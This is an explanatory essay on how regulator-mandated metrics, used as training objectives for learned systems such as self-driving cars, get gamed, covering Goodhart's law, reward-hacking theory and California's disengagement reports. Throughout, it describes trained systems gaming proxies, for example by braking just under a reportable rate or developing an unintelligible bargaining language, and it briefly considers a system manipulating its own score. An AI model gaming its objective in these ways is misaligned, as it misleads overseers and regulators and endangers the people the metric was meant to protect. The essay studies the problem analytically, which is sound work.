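# Regulator-defined performance metrics as training objectives, and how they are gamed

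## Mandated metrics, training objectives and gaming

Regulators often require companies to report a number that describes how a product behaves, or to keep such a number within a limit. Examples of these *mandated metrics* include crash rates for self-driving cars and gaps between the groups of people who see a housing advertisement online. Many of the products are now *learned systems*, which are software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or rewards. A company can train a learned system to improve the number it has to report. The number may then improve without the gain in safety or fairness that the regulator wanted.

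Suppose a rule requires every company that tests self-driving cars to report each time a car brakes harder than a fixed rate, on the theory that hard braking usually means the software detected a danger late. One company penalizes hard braking when training its driving software, and a year later its count has halved. Regulators can't tell from the count alone whether the cars are safer. The software may now detect danger earlier, but it may instead brake just below the reportable rate in situations that call for a full stop, or the company may have moved its testing to quieter streets.

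Hard braking is a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Proxies are common. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give the examples of arrests as a proxy for crime and clicks as a proxy for what people like. A low hard-braking count was decent evidence of good driving while nobody was trying to lower it. Training a system to lower the count weakens that evidence, because the system can learn ways to do so other than driving well.

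### What the regulator does with the number

A company's incentives depend on how the regulator uses the metric. If the regulator only requires disclosure, the metric's value has no legal consequence, and the pressure comes from journalists, investors and customers who compare companies. That pressure continues however well a company scores, since a rival may always have a lower count. The company therefore benefits from anything that improves the comparison, including a favorable choice of which miles to divide the count by.

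If a permit sets a pass mark of fewer than five hard stops per thousand miles, a company at six has a strong reason to improve, but a company at four has almost none. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a study of English hospital targets, describe "threshold effects", where performance clusters around the target. They also describe a ratchet effect from Soviet industry, where a wise factory director would beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. The usual explanation is that a big surplus led to a higher plan the next year. A self-driving company that expects strong results to bring a tighter limit has the same reason to hold back.

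The metric can also trigger enforcement, such as an investigation or a permit suspension, when a company crosses a threshold. The number matters little until the company nears that threshold, where a single event can have serious consequences. The company therefore has an incentive to influence how individual events are classified, such as whether a stop exceeded the reportable rate or whether the car was still in automated mode at the time. It also has a reason to keep its cars away from places where such events happen. Because a regulator may collect a number for disclosure and later turn it into a limit, companies have some reason to treat any reported number as a future pass mark.

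### How the number enters training

A modern driving system has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it steers and brakes in response to camera images. Training starts with parameters that make the system drive badly. A computer runs the system on an example, scores the result, works out which small changes to the parameters would have improved the score, and makes them. It repeats this many times, often millions. If the score measures error, such as the distance between the system's steering and a human driver's, engineers call it a *loss*, and training lowers it. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, usually in a simulator, and training raises a score called the *reward*. In both cases the score is the *training objective*, and nobody writes out the resulting behaviour. Thomas and Uminsky point out that a standard textbook defines training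 a deep network as finding parameters that reduce a cost function, so a measure is the target by definition, even without a regulator.

The most direct route for a mandated metric is into the reward itself. Let *d* be the kilometres a car completes on a simulated drive and *h* the number of reportable hard stops. A simple reward would be

R = d − λh

where λ sets the price of a stop. With λ = 2, one hard stop costs as much as two kilometres of lost progress, and training will favour any change in behaviour that avoids the stop for less than that. Researchers have considered regulators' numbers for this purpose. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) names the metrics of regulatory agencies as one source of inspiration for driving rewards, among them California's miles per disengagement (a disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing), though it also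 records the criticism that this figure ignores how difficult the driving was.

A company can instead make the metric a *constraint*, so that training maximises d while keeping h at or below some limit c. Reducing hard braking further below the limit is not rewarded. If a little more hard braking allows a little more progress, training will tend to settle close to c. This reproduces the pass-mark incentive inside the software.

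The metric can also influence the system after training. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of its system without reference to hard braking, counts the hard-braking events for each, and releases the version with the fewest. The count determines which version is released, even though it never affected any version's parameters. Managers' targets are the least visible way for the metric to influence the system. An engineer whose bonus depends on the count will consider it when choosing data, simulated scenarios and test routes. So will whoever instructs the safety drivers, the people who sit in test cars ready to take over. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* notes that safety drivers' habits can push miles per disengagement and miles per collision in opposite directions, since many takeovers prevent a crash. A team could increase its miles per disengagement by asking safety drivers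 to wait longer before taking over, but have more collisions as a result.

These routes differ in *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a training process or a company searches for ways to improve a number. Choosing among twenty versions is a much weaker search than making millions of reward-driven adjustments.

### Gaming, improvement and misreporting

*Gaming* means improving a metric without improving the goal behind it, or while making that goal worse, whether or not anyone intends it. If new software lets a car detect a stalled truck from 150 metres instead of 80 and slow down gently, the hard-braking count and the danger both fall, which is honest improvement. If the count falls because the car now brakes just under the reportable rate when a pedestrian steps out, and takes longer to stop, that is gaming. If the car brakes as hard and as often as before but the company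 leaves some of the stops out of its report, that is *misreporting*. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reserves the word "cheating" for "explicitly breaking rules". The distinction matters in practice because an auditor can find missing events by comparing the report with the car's logs, but would find nothing wrong with the report on the softly braking car, since every figure in it is true.

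Real cases mix gaming with false records. When England set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients being seen within four hours, but Thomas and Uminsky report that only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they were. Gaming, false records and errors in patients' memories could each explain part of the gap, but the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

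The line between gaming and honest improvement is also blurry. If a robotaxi company stops serving a junction where its cars keep braking hard, fewer people are at risk there, but the cars drive no better than before. No one can say whether this is gaming until the regulator has said what the metric is for. It may be an improvement if the goal is fewer injuries this year, but it is gaming if the goal is to find out whether the cars are ready for the whole city.

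Fairness metrics can also be gamed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI, gives the example of classifiers tuned to pass a demographic parity test (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) but which still discriminate through other variables that track group membership.

People who game a hospital target generally know what the target was for, but a learned system can game a metric even when nobody, including its engineers, knows the metric's purpose. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to rewards that designers misspecify by accident. The true goal is hard to define, so they use a proxy, and the proxy has a bug or omits something that nobody thought of. During training, the system's behaviour varies slightly from one attempt to the next. Some variations lower the hard-braking count through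 earlier detection and others through weaker braking. Training reinforces both kinds because it uses only the reward, and weaker braking may well become the dominant behaviour if it is easier to reach.

The omission can be innocent, as in one experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a program to negotiate by having it bargain against earlier versions of itself. They wanted the bargaining to stay intelligible to people, but they rewarded successful deals without penalizing unintelligible language. The program developed a bargaining language that worked well against its earlier versions but that no person could follow.

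Designers would struggle to check a reward function for unwanted behaviour before training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers automated driving, found only one method for validating rewards, a manual list of eight sanity checks. One check is for whether the reward encourages unwanted behaviour, which the review considers impractical to verify by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Diagnosing problems afterwards is also hard. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), on driving systems and a benchmark score, finds that a better score need not mean better results on other measures, but does not conclude that training singled out any particular flaw. A rule that forbids only deliberate manipulation would miss most of these problems, since there may be no deliberate act to find.

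### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general observation is older than machine learning. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on lending, because if it held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. In 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply grew far faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, blames this largely on the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates. He also noticed that across developed countries in those years, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred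 indicator.

Charles Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, in which a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

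Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on that test. Campbell was describing people who exploit a number, whereas Goodhart's point was that an inference can fail once the rules change. A learned system can go wrong in Goodhart's way even if nobody sets out to exploit the number.

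### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that the single phrase "Goodhart's law" runs together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the metric is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal, selecting for a high M partly selects for luck. For example, the version a company releases because it had the fewest hard stops may have been tested, by chance, on the easiest streets. If true quality and luck are normally distributed with equal variance across versions, luck accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average version, on average. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but it is fairly benign because the winner is still expected to be better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest kind of failure to beat, since a statistician who knows the size of the noise can discount the score accordingly.

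*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range where the proxy was observed to work. Among ordinary cars, fewer hard stops may go with better driving, but a car that never stops hard will not do so even when a child is in the road. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimization gets stronger.

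In *causal* failure, the metric and the goal are correlated, but acting on the metric does not affect the goal. For example, attentive drivers rarely brake hard, but capping the force of the brakes would reduce hard braking without making drivers more attentive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example for language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, training on a score that favours length will produce longer answers of the same quality.

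*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a company knows the rule and schedules its test miles for empty suburban streets. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The second party could in principle be the learned system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not cover that case because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their own score, and it warns that its results may not apply to models that can.

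The four kinds of failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme often occur together, and a mandated metric can produce them both within the company and between the agency and the company. The scheme defines the "regulator" as anyone who selects or intervenes by the metric, so the company is the regulator of its own training. Regressional, extremal and causal failures can all arise there even if every employee acts in good faith. The failure between the agency and the company most closely fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call the non-causal cobra effect. The agency attaches an incentive to its metric, so the company's goal becomes its old goal plus that metric. The company then only optimizes, without tampering with anything, and the noise and extrapolation errors already in the metric grow with the optimization pressure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi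 and Hoang, 2024) proves that the resulting harm depends on the shape of those errors as well as on the pressure.

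## When optimizing an imperfect measure does harm

The equation behind regressional failure, in which a metric equals the goal plus noise, can also describe more serious harm:

M = U + E

U is the goal, M is the metric, and E is the error, meaning anything that changes M without changing U. Higher values are better, so a count of hard stops enters M with a minus sign. A company sees M but not U or E, so training and selection can only favour versions with a high M. Whether this does harm depends on whether the high values of M come from U or from E.

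### Normal errors

The measure M is the sum of the goal U and an error E. If U and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, half of any gain in M is, on average, a gain in U, because the two play identical roles in the sum. If their variances differ, U's share is its variance divided by the total variance. For example, if U has three times the variance of E, its share is three quarters.

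If U and E both have a standard deviation of 1, a company that picks the version with the highest M out of twenty can expect it to have an M of about 2.6 and a U of about 1.3. With a million versions, it can expect an M of about 6.9 and a U of about 3.4. The company overestimates its winner by a factor of two in both cases, but the larger search still gives it a much safer system. However, M is much less reliable for ranking the best versions, because its correlation with U is 0.71 across all versions but only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent.

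Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this case to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the goal's share of a gain in M is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is still one half when the variances are equal. They call the result "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with M among top scorers falls to zero. The share is negative only if the error varies more than the goal and is negatively correlated with it, and in that case M would correlate negatively with the goal before anyone optimized it. So when the goal and error are jointly normal, optimizing a metric that correlates positively with the goal continues to improve the goal.

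### Heavy-tailed errors

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly probabilities shrink as values become more extreme. They shrink very fast in a normal distribution and much more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law.

Suppose half of all versions are safe (U = 1), half are unsafe (U = −1), and the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A safe version scores above 2 whenever its error exceeds 1, which always happens. An unsafe version needs an error above 3, which happens once in 27 times, so 96 percent of the versions that score above 2 are safe. If the bar rises to 10, a safe version needs an error above 9 and an unsafe one needs an error above 11, which is a little over half as likely, so only 65 percent of the versions that pass are safe. At a bar of 100 the figure is 51.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from picking at random. If the errors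 were normally distributed, the safe share would approach 100 percent as the bar rose.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, combined with an independent power-law error. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average it has with no selection. They also derive a rough limit on selection. If the metric and the goal have correlation r, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about half of the candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

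Those limits apply to heavy-tailed errors. Even then, if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, very high scores mostly reflect very good systems, and the metric works better the more strictly a company selects. In one example where both tails are heavy but the error's is heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find harm only once selection is as strict as about one candidate in four million. A company choosing among twenty versions is far less selective than that. A training run with millions of adjustments might reach that level, although its adjustments are not independent draws from a pool.

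A metric can do more damage when its error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the error tends to be largest when the goal is lowest, and stricter selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, so a rule-writer can't rely on tail weight alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the harm is unlimited even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking only averages and variances would not reveal the problem.

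The paper also simulates a recommendation algorithm whose user gets hooked on whatever it has already shown. The metric underestimates this effect but still has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The candidate with the highest metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539.

Engineers often try to prevent this kind of failure by penalizing a system for straying from how it behaved before training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the usual penalty can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. A system can behave as before almost all the time but, on rare occasions, do something whose score is far too high. Its average score can then rise without limit, with only a tiny penalty and without any progress towards the goal. The penalty does work when errors are light-tailed and independent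 of how well the system serves the goal. The scores they sampled from two reward models for language systems looked mostly light-tailed, though they think independence probably fails in practice. Capping the reward also rules out this particular failure.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Reinforcement learning changes one system step by step instead of picking from a pool, and it can do harm without any extreme errors. Let *a* be how much earlier a car detects hazards than it did before training, and *s* how much more softly it brakes. Suppose true safety is U = 2a − s, while the hard-stop metric is M = 2a + s. Training changes *a* and *s* in the direction that increases M fastest, which raises *a* by two units for every unit of *s*. If the sensors limit *a* to 1, M is 2.5 and U is 1.5 when training reaches that limit. After that, M can rise only through softer braking. If *s*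 can go as high as 2, M ends at 4 and U is back at 0.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is how the problem arises in general. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and the paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward points in some direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training inside the solid improves both. When training reaches a face, such as the sensor limit, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

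Their experiments used small simulated worlds, including grids, a grid with a cliff, and random networks of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to create ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of cases, which shows that a rise and fall in the true reward is common but not inevitable. The figure doesn't estimate how often a mandated metric would fail, because any drop counted, however small, and nobody had designed the proxies to capture a goal.

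Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. Engineers set an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, then stop when the proxy's gain per unit of behavioural change falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the braking example, the angle is 53 degrees and the steepest gain is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The gain drops to 1 beyond the sensor limit, so training stops at the limit and U stays at 1.5.

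The guarantee covers every true reward within the bound, but it fails if the bound is wrong. If the engineers had assumed 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.76 and training would have continued until U was back at zero. The rule also sacrifices reward, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the bound could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the experiments, it prevented every drop but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

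### Proxies that cannot mislead

A rule-writer might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but switching to a set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy never leaves the owner worse off. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

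Very few proxies pass this test once a system can vary its behaviour continuously, for instance by choosing each action with any probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. In the braking example, even if the regulator improves the metric to M = 2a − 0.9s, which is very close to U = 2a − s, raising *a* by 1 and *s* by 2.1 increases M by 0.11 and lowers U by 0.1. Making the metric more accurate reduces such conflicts but doesn't remove them. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help either.

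For a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A metric that a company uses only to choose among twenty finished versions could therefore be unhackable, even if it would be hackable as a reward. The proof doesn't show that any particular metric has this property.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts conflicts that may never arise in training, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs if the optimized system does worse on the true reward than a baseline such as typical human driving. That is closer to what a licensing agency needs to know, but it can miss gains that are made and then lost. The car in the braking example loses all the safety it gained during optimization, but it passes the looser test against its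 starting point because it ends up exactly as safe as it began.

### What the metric leaves out

Economists studied a related problem in employment contracts decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to teach the basic skills that are tested, but it may also lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

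Suppose an engineering team has 100 hours to divide between reducing hard stops, which the regulator counts, and improving how the car responds to emergency vehicles, which nobody measures. Spending h hours on either task yields √h units of benefit. The team values both benefits equally, but it also receives a bonus of *p* for each unit of measured benefit. It does best by spending (1 + p)² times as many hours on hard stops as on emergency vehicles.

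| Bonus *p* | Hours on hard stops | Hours on emergency vehicles | Measured benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |

Every increase in the bonus improves the reported number and makes the overall result worse.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided among these qualities. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all of that work into being punctual. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract has no bonus, however well the homeowner can measure punctuality.

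The argument depends on the tasks competing for hours. The case for rewarding the measured task is stronger if work on one task makes the other easier, as better cameras might help with both hard stops and emergency vehicles. A bonus can also increase the total hours worked, which the example rules out by fixing them at 100.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to trained AI systems. For each aspect of quality, they divide its weight in the system's behaviour by the weight it deserves, and predict the most neglect where this ratio is lowest. Aspects that the evaluation doesn't cover always have the lowest ratios. Engineers can estimate the ratios before release because they can inspect their own reward function, whereas a school can't inspect a teacher's motives. The proof assumes that the system behaves as if it had limited effort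 to divide and gave the true goal some weight. The second assumption may not hold. Most teachers care about more than the test, but a system trained only on the metric may have no reason to spend effort on anything else.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that improves some attributes of the world by using resources that other attributes need. In the paper's example, a recommendation service should provide advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being, but its objective can include only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, total value rises at first and eventually turns negative. More generally, the paper shows that optimizing any fixed objective that leaves out an attribute eventually does unlimited harm, provided that each attribute matters less (or takes more resources to increase) the more of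 it there is, and that the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

They find two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes at their current levels while it improves the others, or people can keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. Revision works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

### Questions for a rule-writer

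Training on a mandated metric is safe under conditions that a rule-writer can put as questions. Real regulation fails several of them.

- Is there a single goal? Every model above treats U as one agreed quantity. An agency may want fewer injuries, better transport for disabled passengers and honest evidence of readiness, and training on a metric can serve one of these while harming another.

- Can a system score extremely well for reasons unrelated to the goal? Many mandated metrics have a natural limit, since a crash count can't fall below zero, so the unlimited scores in the theorems don't arise. The rule-writer should ask instead what kinds of system reach the limit. A car that never exceeds walking pace may have no hard stops.

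- Are the errors unrelated to the goal? Probably not. A company with unsafe software has the most to gain from errors in its favour, and therefore the most reason to look for them. None of these models covers misreporting, which adds a further error that the company controls.

- How closely does the metric track the goal, and among which systems? The selection limit needs a correlation and the stopping rule needs an angle. An agency will usually have data from a few companies, with few serious crashes, all from before anyone trained on the metric. Such data say little about the tail or about the systems that training will produce.

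- How hard will companies optimize? Picking among a few versions is much safer than using the metric as a reward, but an agency may not know which a company does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about far more capable systems. They argue that a fixed objective based on outcomes is safe only if someone limits the system's capabilities, and that the right limit can still give good results.

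- What does the metric leave out, and does it compete with what the metric counts? If it does, the rule needs some way to stop the omitted qualities from getting worse. That is difficult for qualities that nobody measures, and impossible to write down for those that nobody has thought of.

- Can anyone measure the goal directly from time to time, even at great expense? Karwowski and colleagues suggest expert judgement as a way to estimate how far a proxy is from the true reward. The same checks could show when the goal has started to fall. They help only if the agency can then halt the training or change the metric, and an agency that takes two years to amend a rule can't keep up with software that changes every month.

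## Choosing what to count: disengagement reports in California

From September 2014 to April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, or switches to manual control. The count was easy to collect and understand, and it became the industry's best-known measure of progress. Companies could improve it in several ways without making their cars drive better.

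### What companies had to report

California's legislature opened public roads to automated test cars in 2012, and the DMV's first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history attached to *Section 227.00* of the California Code of Regulations. The reporting rule, *Section 227.50*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode when the technology has failed or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, a deactivation counted if safety required someone to switch the automation off.

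Every company with a testing permit filed a yearly report. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had ended automated driving. It also gave the miles each car drove in automated mode each month. The rule set no limit on disengagements and did not require companies to report a rate. Journalists, investors and the companies themselves divided the miles by the disengagements and compared the results.

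Those comparisons looked odd from the first year. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, counted 2,704 disengagements at seven companies between October 2014 and November 2015. Google had 341 in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles, while Bosch had 625 in 935 miles. Tesla reported zero and didn't state its mileage.

The last reports covered December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, had no test driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The reports did not cover commercial driving under a deployment permit. A bill before the California Legislature in 2023–24 would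 have extended them to that driving from July 2025, but companies still did not have to report it in February 2026.

### Two official readings of the rule

Official accounts disagree about which takeovers companies had to report. The old rule's definition seems to exclude a driver switching to manual control to park, because safety doesn't require the switch. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The Assembly's background paper, written a few months later, repeats the narrow definition.

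Some companies clearly used the narrow definition. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, wrote in its report on 2016 that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year and that the vast majority of these events were routine. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* reproduces the passage. The California DMV knew that companies filtered the takeovers they reported, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed requiring them to report every disengagement, including those that a company later judged unnecessary after replaying the situation in simulation.

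The two readings can give very different results. Suppose a car drives 10,000 miles with 200 takeovers, four of which were needed for safety. It averages 50 miles per disengagement on the broad reading and 2,500 on the narrow one. The narrow count is much closer to what the public wants to know, since most of the takeovers in the broad count have no bearing on safety. But the company decides which takeovers belong in the narrow count, while the broad count leaves it little room for argument.

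The disagreement also affects how to judge the repeal. The DMV criticized the old metric for counting routine events, but the rule's text had excluded most of them from the start.

### Raising the number without driving better

A change at Apple shows how much the choice of threshold can improve the reported figure, even if the car gets no better. Until June 2018 Apple reported disengagements using an approach that its letter to the DMV called "over-inclusive", according to AppleInsider. From July it disclosed only "Important Disengagements", those that could have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reported that Apple's cars went 2,005 miles between disengagements by that standard, against 1.1 miles on the full data. The new figure is about 1,800 times the old one. Better software may explain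 some of that gap, but the change in what Apple counted surely explains most of it. Apple told the DMV what it had done, and the wording of the rule arguably supported the new threshold, so this was not misreporting. There is also no evidence that Apple made the change to look better.

According to The Robot Report, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, wrote that it averaged one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles in 2020 and had none in the last three months of the year. The word "reportable" implies that its drivers also took over at other times, which the narrow definition allowed Cruise to leave out.

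Even a real count can mislead when it is small. Apple reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles in 2019 and 130 in 18,805 miles in 2020, so its rate went from 118 miles per disengagement to 145. If disengagements occur independently, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, though Fortune (2021) took it as a sign that the technology had improved.

Easier roads also raise the number. Fenwick (2020), an article from a law firm that works with technology companies, reports that some companies accused competitors of making their test miles easier over time so that the trend would look like progress. The article doesn't name the accused companies or give route data, so the accusation is unproven, though the incentive is obvious. Outsiders could not have checked it from the disengagement reports, because companies gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.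 Without that, nobody could calculate separate rates for city streets and freeways.

A company could also take its difficult tests to another state, because California counted only driving on its own public roads. Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, who said that to look good he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do the real testing elsewhere. He was speaking hypothetically, and there seems to be no documented case of a company doing this for the sake of the metric. Uber did move its test cars to Arizona, but only after losing a dispute with California over whether it needed a permit. Excluding out-of-state driving could also make a company look worse. Fenwick quotes the transport reporter Jack Stewart, who pointed out that a firm might test its newest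 and buggiest software near its Californian headquarters while running a smooth service in Arizona that never appeared in the reports.

The most worrying method is for safety drivers to wait longer before they take over. Here too, there is evidence of an incentive and an opportunity, but no documented case of a company telling its drivers to hesitate. The opportunity is large. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found that human drivers started an average of 86 percent of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023. Some of those drivers took over only as a precaution.

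A field test outside California suggests how much drivers' habits could affect the distance per takeover. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a research van 236 kilometres in ordinary traffic and studied the logs of all 30 takeovers. In six of them, they found no fault in the system, only an over-cautious driver. If the driver had not intervened those six times, the distance per takeover would have risen from 7.9 to 9.8 kilometres with the same software. But a driver can't know in advance which takeovers are unnecessary. In two other cases, the connection between the software and the van failed while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road, so a driver who had learned to wait would have reacted late.

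The metric also discouraged some useful tests. A company that seeks out situations its cars can't yet handle will have many takeovers and look less ready than its rivals, even if it learns faster and every test is safe. Fenwick makes this point and adds that the reports did not count simulation, where Waymo was driving 20 million miles a day.

### Critics and defenders of the reports

Smith called comparing companies' disengagement rates "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives it creates. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, Brad Templeton (2019) argued that the reports measure the wrong thing. He thought the public should care whether testing is safe, which depends on the car and its safety driver together, while disengagements describe the quality of the prototype. A clumsy prototype with an alert driver may endanger nobody. He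 also thought the metric pushed companies towards unsafe conduct.

Early in 2019, Waymo announced that its disengagement rate had halved, to one per 11,017 miles, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job (Waymo, 2019). A year later it changed its position and said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish it from competitors (quoted in Claims Journal, 2020). Waymo was near the top of the table at the time, and people often cited the figures as evidence that it led the field (Lincoln Daily News, 2020), so poor results do not explain the complaint. But a leading company has little to gain from yearly comparisons and could lose its lead, and like any company, Waymo may prefer to choose which figures the public sees.

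Industry-wide averages were no more informative. Khan and colleagues summarize an earlier analysis that counted 159,840 disengagements in about 3.7 million miles of testing from September 2014 to November 2018. Two companies accounted for roughly 147,000 of these, and the earlier researchers excluded both because the companies gave every takeover by a driver the same description, "operator takeover". Written explanations elsewhere often gave just as little detail. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4 percent of reports for 2022 and 2023.

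People defended the reports because they had almost no other information about the testing. Fenwick criticised the reports but acknowledged that other states required hardly any reporting and that the companies' own safety publications read more like promotional material. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* valued the reports as a "unique glimpse" of how much companies were testing, where, and what went wrong. Consumer Watchdog used them in early 2018 to argue that the cars still needed a human driver, and called them a window into the technology, as Automotive Testing Technology International reported.

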